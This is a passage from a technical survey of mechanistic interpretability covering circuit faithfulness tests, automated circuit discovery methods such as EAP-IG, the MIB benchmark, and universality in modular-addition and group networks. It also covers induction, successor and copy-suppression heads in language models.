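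Redundancy also weakens the faithfulness test. Suppose a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. One circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when researchers remove the same heads from both. One of the parallel circuits would fail this test, because removing all its heads would leave nothing in the circuit but a working copy in the full model. The IOI circuit did well when the researchers removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, some left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is missing part of what the model uses for this task.

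A minimal circuit has no irrelevant parts. Removing any one of its heads should make a clear difference in at least one situation, perhaps with other heads already removed. All 26 heads passed this test, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. The circuit finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, so it should make more errors if both names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

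The account covers only attention heads, and all the tests above left the MLP blocks in place. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of those blocks together made the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads are not strictly sufficient on their own.

### Automated discovery

Researchers traced the IOI circuit through a series of experiments that they designed as they went along. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching. It starts with all the edges between a model's components and works back from the output. At each edge, it gives the receiving component the sender's corrupted output in place of the clean one. If the model's predictions change by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit, so a higher threshold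 gives a smaller circuit. ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had previously found by hand.

The drawback is cost. ACDC needs a run of the model for each edge, and GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂zᵥ,

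where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, zᵥ is v's input, and L is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. The first factor is how much the sender's output would change, and the second is how sensitive the loss is to a small change in what the receiver takes in. Two forward runs and one backward run, which computes all the gradients at once, are enough to score every edge.

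The estimate fails where the gradient is flat at the clean prompt, the problem that led to integrated gradients for input attribution. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the same solution and called the result EAP-IG. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ.

Here z and z′ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough, so EAP-IG needs a few forward and backward passes per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has.

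Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and sometimes far more so. For making a verb agree with its subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because EAP underrated an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. Yet EAP's circuits can share most of their components with circuits found by patching. Circuits that differ in only a few components may therefore function very differently, and Hanna and colleagues advise against using overlap as a substitute for testing faithfulness.

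EAP-IG still only approximates patching. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, whereas circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks and measures, which made it hard to tell whether methods were improving. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark, with IOI, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions as tasks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small network that the researchers trained to implement a known circuit. For a circuit C in a model N, faithfulness is

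f = [M(C) − M(∅)] / [M(N) − M(∅)],

where M is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit separates the right answer from the wrong one exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Any method can reach a faithfulness of 1 by including the whole network, so MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two scores from the results. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding components that help. The second is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which rewards matching the full model, including the components that work against the right answer. A method that left out the negative name movers might do well on the first score and badly on the second.

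The version of EAP-IG described above did best on average on both. On IOI, its distance from the full model was between 0.01 and 0.04 in the four language models, where 0 is perfect, while random circuits scored about 0.7. But on the hardest science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, it scored 0.22, slightly worse than plain EAP at 0.18. Exact patching of each edge was not always better than the approximation, scoring 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

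*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods, which raised the area under the curve for IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Values can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits the components that work against the right answer can give that answer more weight than the full model does. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful from sample to sample. Its circuits usually matched the full model about as closely as EAP-IG's, but were much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

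All these methods identify a circuit's parts but not what the parts do. Wang and colleagues needed a separate round of experiments to give a head a label like "name mover". According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), this second step still largely needs human analysis. This step also matters most for deciding whether two models use the same algorithm.

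### How much the scores depend on the test

Miller and colleagues retested the original IOI circuit and found that its 87% score depended heavily on how the test was run. The score rose, with a median well above 100%, when they ablated individual edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with those from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence instead of only where the circuit does not use them. It was also much lower when they averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage, instead of taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of such choices.

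Some choices about how to ablate have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges. Other choices, such as what replaces an ablated activation, can change which edges count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so under that test the edge belongs to the circuit. It doesn't belong if the test replaces the activation with one from another input, because the positions stay intact. Three automated methods, including ACDC, had seemed to miss part of the true circuit in this model and one other. They recovered it perfectly once the researchers used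 the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it.

Two scores may disagree because they measure different things, which makes the fragility less damaging than it appears. This does not explain the variation between prompts, however. Even with the method fixed, the IOI circuit's score varied widely from sentence to sentence, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. The circuit matches the model on average but often fails to match it on individual sentences.

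A comparison across model families shows how much a circuit's score can depend on the measure used. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs several discovery methods and tests in a common format. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in six models for IOI and for the greater-than task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They then gave each circuit a patching score and an ablation score. For the patching score, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. For the ablation score, they set those activations to zero. On both scores, 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt.

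| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, ablation | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

The patching scores are all at least 0.91, but the ablation scores run from 0.24 to 1.00, so the patching scores alone don't show how unevenly EAP-IG works across families. On IOI, Gemma's circuit has a slightly higher patching score than Phi-2's but only a quarter of its ablation score. Plausibly, Gemma's circuit contains nearly everything that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, but relies on steady contributions from the rest of the network, which patching leaves in place and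 zero ablation removes.

The circuits in this comparison are also large, keeping about 70% of the model's components at the setting Seth and colleagues used (371 of 528 in Llama). A high patching score is therefore less impressive than it would be for the original circuit of 26 heads. It is more striking that removing the other 30% can do so much damage. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour under patching, but when everything else was set to zero, its output favoured complying.

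A circuit can score high on both patching and ablation and still differ from the one already known. Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each one's 15 top-ranked components with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' original account. EAP-IG found nine of those heads. CD-T found none, although it scored 0.89 on patching and a perfect 1.00 on ablation, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues had left the MLP blocks in place throughout, so CD-T may have picked up a part of the computation that they did not examine.

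Bayat Makou and colleagues, citing work by Shi and colleagues from 2024 among others, report that many published circuits fail tests that require them to be both sufficient and necessary. They also cite evidence that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. The parts of a circuit that fails such tests may still matter. For example, the evidence that the name movers copy names does not rest on the overall faithfulness score. But it would be a mistake to treat a published circuit as the full mechanism and then look for an exact copy of it elsewhere.

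Different discovery methods can also find different circuits for the same task in the same model. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and a related method on the same tasks and models, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of components they share divided by the number found in either) of only 0.23. If two studies report different circuits for one task in two models, the difference may come from the models or from the methods, and researchers can only tell which by applying the same method to both models.

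## Do small networks trained on the same problem learn the same algorithm?

Universality is hard to test in language models because nobody has a complete description of the tasks they perform, and any comparison depends on the method used to find circuits. Small networks trained on a single mathematical problem avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers know the task exactly and can run the network on every possible input. They can also train hundreds of copies that differ only in their random seed, and the networks are small enough that they can often work out the algorithm from the weights.

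The standard problem is modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, the network has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. People do this with p = 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 o'clock ends at 1.

### The trigonometric algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

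The network's embedding places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it puts a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP block then multiply and combine these values, following two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

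This gives the position of the sum on the circle. Subtracting p from the sum changes the angle by a whole number of turns, so the circle takes care of the remainder automatically. For each possible answer c, the output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc), and a third identity turns the products into a score:

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network does this for a few frequencies at once and adds up the results, so the logit for c is approximately a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

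Take a = 3, b = 5 and p = 7. The sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. With two equally weighted frequencies, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The answer c = 1 scores highest with either frequency alone, but its lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60 when the network uses both, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. With p = 113, a single frequency would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of the runners-up.

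The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits made the network's loss, a measure of its error, much higher. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

### The clock and the pizza

This algorithm has to multiply a function of a by a function of b. Attention makes that easier, because a head multiplies the information it copies by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention weights. In the examples they analysed most closely, both kinds of network learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. But the network with constant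 attention did not seem to follow the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the Clock, and they named its method the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

The part in the large brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same remainder therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only has to work out which line, much as one might ask which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The factor in front can be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre, so the network needs absolute values to ignore the sign. ReLU neurons provide these easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network can then use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t to turn the half-angle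 into the full one. The final score for c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 is 1. The Clock scores this answer 1 in all three cases, while the Pizza scores it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. When a and b are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the lines are hard to tell apart. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their constant-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the ordinary network got them all right.

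Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to classify networks automatically. The first compares how small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect a logit. The effects should match in a Pizza but generally not in a Clock. Their similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The second measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs (a, b) that are the same distance apart, relative to its overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 in the constant-attention network, where the logit depended strongly on distance, and 0.85 in the ordinary one.

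They then trained networks with different blends of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. The transition was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. The researchers attribute this to width making the linear layers more capable but doing less for attention, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks may combine the algorithms, using a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

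Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of their one-layer networks and in 6% to 12% of their networks with two to four layers. The other networks had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and they left most of these unexplained. Their comparison of Clock and Pizza therefore covers a minority of the networks they trained.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that ordinary and constant attention lead to different algorithms. They looked at what each first-layer neuron receives before its ReLU, which is usually close to

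cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ vary from neuron to neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, then all the neurons with one frequency together carry only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's midpoint apart from its scale. Plotted for every pair of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the two points separate, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases nearly matched with both kinds of attention. The disc even appeared in a trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

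This changes the explanation of the ordinary network, which was thought to compute the angle of the sum before its MLP block but apparently does not. However, the two kinds of network still scored very differently on Zhong and colleagues' measurements, and a shared shape in the first layer does not by itself explain why. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side, and these formed a torus. They count the torus and the disc as one family because adding the points for a and b turns the torus into the disc. This is a looser standard of sameness, since the torus retains information that the disc loses.

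### Groups, and weak and strong universality

Modular addition is an example of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo each element. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the trigonometric algorithm to every finite group.

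They used representations in the mathematical sense. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

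If c is the right answer, the matrix in the third step is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, each frequency w gives a different representation, in which ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa. The trace is then 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the earlier score.

Each group has a finite list of irreducible representations, which combine to form all its others, and a network may use any selection of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm based on these representations, but that the selection varied. Over 50 seeds on S5, networks most often learned two representations, the one-dimensional "sign", which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Other seeds learned different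 representations or more of them, though none learned the six-dimensional one. Networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of dimension. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs, although they had more parameters.

Chughtai and colleagues used these results to separate two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that they share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The results supported the weak version and contradicted the strong one. A researcher who had analysed one S5 network would have a short list of representations to look for in the next, but would not know which of them it had learned.

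Some of this variation is expected. In addition modulo a prime, multiplying every number by the same constant converts one frequency into another without changing the problem, so nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 15. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases almost certainly gives the right answer if it is wide enough, whatever non-zero frequencies its neurons have. For groups in general, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses a mathematical model of training to show that random starting weights make each non-trivial representation equally likely to become dominant in a neuron. Representations were much less evenly distributed in the S5 networks, so something other than chance must favour some of them in practice.

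### Cosets or matrix multiplication?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on S5 with the same network design but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

To see how their alternative works, suppose someone shuffles five cards twice, and we want to know whether card 5 ends up in place 1. It does if the place where the first shuffle puts card 5 is also the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1. A neuron can compare these two places by addition. For places 1 to 5, it receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first shuffle and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second, so the total is zero only when the places match. A positive total activates the neuron, which counts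 against every answer with card 5 in place 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed does the same for negative totals. Checking all 25 combinations of a card and a place is enough to identify the combined shuffle.

The shuffles that put a particular card in a particular place form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. Stander and colleagues studied 228 networks trained on S5 or on the rearrangements of six objects. They found that over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some smaller group than they did overall. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They also swapped each ReLU for an absolute value, which lets one neuron replace the pair described above. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, as their account predicts. They argue that the logits matched the traces in the earlier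 study because the number of cosets that two elements share correlates with the traces.

Two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about which algorithm it had learned, though both supported their accounts with ablations. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks trained on other tasks have also found several explanations that pass the same tests.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. In the networks they trained, each circuit uses a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Weights built from these vectors follow a single representation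 and are also constant on cosets, so each team had described one property of the same structure. The vectors may also explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors. A circuit for the other four-dimensional representation needs at least 100, and networks learn that representation less often.

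To test their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the account describes the weights well, the proven minimum should be close to the true accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S5. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but could guarantee nothing for roughly half. A similar program based on cosets alone failed on every network. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply. The effects were in the same direction as before, so those interventions are weak evidence for cosets.

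An explanation may still be correct when its guarantee fails, because the proof may make overly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves out. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good guarantee, many departed from the pattern, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Some of these networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, possibly because training got stuck at a worse solution. All 100 networks had the same design and task, so the random seed alone may determine whether a network learns the clean version of the circuit.

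### How the level of description changes the answer

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes one description that covers Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary MLPs. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks do something similar even when the modulus is a prime such as 113, which cannot be split into smaller factors. A neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits them all. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations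 of one algorithm.

This description is broad, but it makes a testable prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally, the right answer scores m. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound on how many frequencies are enough to give that answer a clear lead. For a modulus of 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its score. For a modulus of 10,000, nine are enough. The number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found the same growth in trained Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs. In most of their training set-ups, they could also replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

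There is also some evidence that the algorithm does not depend on the exact nonlinear function in the neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that two-layer networks trained with ReLU still add perfectly when researchers then replace ReLU with any of a broad class of other functions.

A network's design can still make a difference at this level. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every available frequency instead of a handful, and the number available is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces the number used, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but their evidence comes from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' work on permutations. The permutation evidence is weaker than it looked, because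 Wu and colleagues found the coset account incomplete.

Whether these networks learn the same algorithm depends on how much detail we use to describe it. Nearly all the networks in these studies of modular addition combine several rough, periodic clues about the sum, so at that level they learn the same algorithm. What they do with the points on each circle may depend on their design, but researchers still disagree about whether it does. The frequencies usually differ even between two networks of the same design trained from different seeds.

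The best level of abstraction depends on what someone wants to predict. The most abstract account is enough to predict that a network trained on a much larger modulus will need only a few more frequencies. Predicting which sums a network will be least confident about also requires knowing whether it averages points, because a Pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Predicting whether removing frequency 14 will hurt performance requires looking at that network's weights.

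## Which attention heads and circuits recur as models train longer and grow larger?

The networks that learned modular addition shared a general method more often than its details, and much the same is true of language models. Several kinds of attention head appear in nearly every model researchers have checked. They tend to form at about the same point in training, but not in the same place in the network. The evidence is good for a few simple heads, weaker for whole circuits, and patchy for the large, fine-tuned models that people use.

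### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head makes B more likely to come next, so a model can finish a name it has seen only once before. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends one token back, to A, and records in B's residual stream that the token before it was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from A and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. B's key now carries the information that A came before it, so B is the best match and gets most of the attention.
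3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position and raises B's logit.

One ordinary layer is not enough, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. The steps are the same whatever A and B are, which makes these heads easy to test for. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave models a sequence of random tokens, so that memorised word pairs couldn't help, and then repeated it. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying). The prefix-matching score is the average share of the head's attention that goes to that token.

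Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in all the standard models with more than one layer, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 1% or 2% of a large model's training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Before the window, the loss fell by less than 0.15 between those two points. Afterwards it fell by about 0.4, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. This later drop was nearly the same for small and large models.

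To test whether induction heads cause this improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer would be enough. They made each head's key at position j a blend of the keys for that token and the one before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets α. The blend does the job of the previous-token head. One-layer models normally never go through the sudden improvement, but with blended keys they did, and two-layer models went through it sooner. The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all the benefit of earlier text came from the induction heads.

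The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of each, so the evidence there is mostly a correlation in timing. They acknowledged that other heads that combine information across layers might form at the same time and contribute. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supplies some of the missing causal evidence. Removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on an artificial sequence to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But a model has little besides repetition to help it predict an artificial sequence, so induction heads may matter less on ordinary text.

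Two models can both have induction heads and still use different mechanisms, because the term is defined only by a head's behavior. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which a head in an earlier layer attends from the second occurrence of a token to the first and copies the first occurrence's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. This requires the residual stream to contain each token's position, which it does in GPT-2 but not in the models Olsson and colleagues trained.

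Heads that pass the test in a large model may also do more than their counterparts in a small one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head helps with translation. When the same sentence appears in English, French and then German, the head attends from each German word to the English and French words that correspond to the next German word. Another attends to earlier examples of the same abstract pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, even when none of the words match. These heads still repeat random tokens, so the label "induction head" is correct, but it doesn't describe everything they do.

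Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much their results depend on the random seed. Trott's experiment with nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes helps answer this for the previous-token head, the first step in induction. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how much each model's strongest previous-token head attended to the previous token, across all models and checkpoints. The curve rises sharply between steps 512 and 2,000, or after roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens, which fits the timing of induction heads. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and more abruptly, and their strongest heads ended up giving a larger share of their attention to the previous token.

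Attention scores over the course of training had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay low and then rise once at about the same time will be highly correlated, so the narrow range of starting times is better evidence. Position was harder to predict. Scores showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers, and later layers generally attended less to the previous token, but a researcher couldn't use either tendency to decide which layer to look in.

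### Successor heads and copy-suppression heads

Successor heads continue an ordered list, for example by raising the logit of "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found them using only the models' weights. For each head, they computed the matrix

M = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E),

where W_E holds the embeddings of all the tokens, MLP₀ is the first MLP block, W_OV is the set of weights that determines what the head copies, and W_U converts the result into logits. M shows how much the head would raise or lower each possible next token if it attended only to a particular earlier one. The head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher value than any other day. Gould and colleagues repeated this for eight lists, including numbers, months and letters. They called the share of tokens on which a head passes its successor score, and a head with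 a score above one half a successor head.

By this standard, successor heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The exception is GPT-2 Large, where no head reached the threshold, although smaller models in other families have successor heads. A model of that size can presumably still count, so other components, or several weaker heads together, may do the counting. Where a successor head exists, it tends to score well above the model's other heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the runner-up.

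There is some evidence that the models share a representation of the lists as well as a type of head, although the detailed experiments concern a single head in one model. Gould and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the first MLP block in Pythia-1.4B and found ten features that correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second" and "February". When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth", added the one for 7 and applied the successor head, the top answer was "eighth". Similar edits to a higher digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but the features could not control days or letters. SAEs trained on Pythia-2.8B and a medium-sized GPT-2 model showed the same pattern, repeating every ten numbers.

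In ordinary text, that head also helped Pythia-1.4B complete acronyms, such as the "MT" of "Microsoft Test Manager (MTM)". Succession accounted for only about 38% of the reduction in loss that Gould and colleagues attributed to the head. But on each of 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, it contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that head 7 in layer 10 mainly does this. It is one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the IOI circuit. It seemed to work against the model there, but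 it is useful on ordinary text because copying is often a mistake.

McDougall and colleagues wanted to know how much of the head's behaviour this explanation covers. They stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. It could act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting as the next word, and it could only lower the logit of the token it attended to. They then compared the model's predictions with those it made when they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average:

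share explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(averaged),

where D is how far the predictions move from the original ones (their KL divergence). If the stripped head worked exactly like the original, D(stripped) would be zero and the share would be 100%. The result was 76.9%, across a large sample of web text instead of one narrow task. Few explanations of a component in a language model have passed such a broad test.

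The finding also partly explains why disabling the name-mover heads hardly affects the answer in IOI. If nothing copies the name, the copy-suppression heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this effect. They could only partly explain the different mechanism that the backup heads use.

Evidence from other models is limited. In GPT-2 Medium, a similar weight-based test identified two of the three heads that most reduced the correct name's logit on IOI. Pythia models have weaker copy-suppression heads. McDougall and colleagues say they lack a detailed account of how these heads work outside GPT-2 small, so researchers have so far shown only that the behaviour recurs.

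### Following circuits through 300 billion tokens

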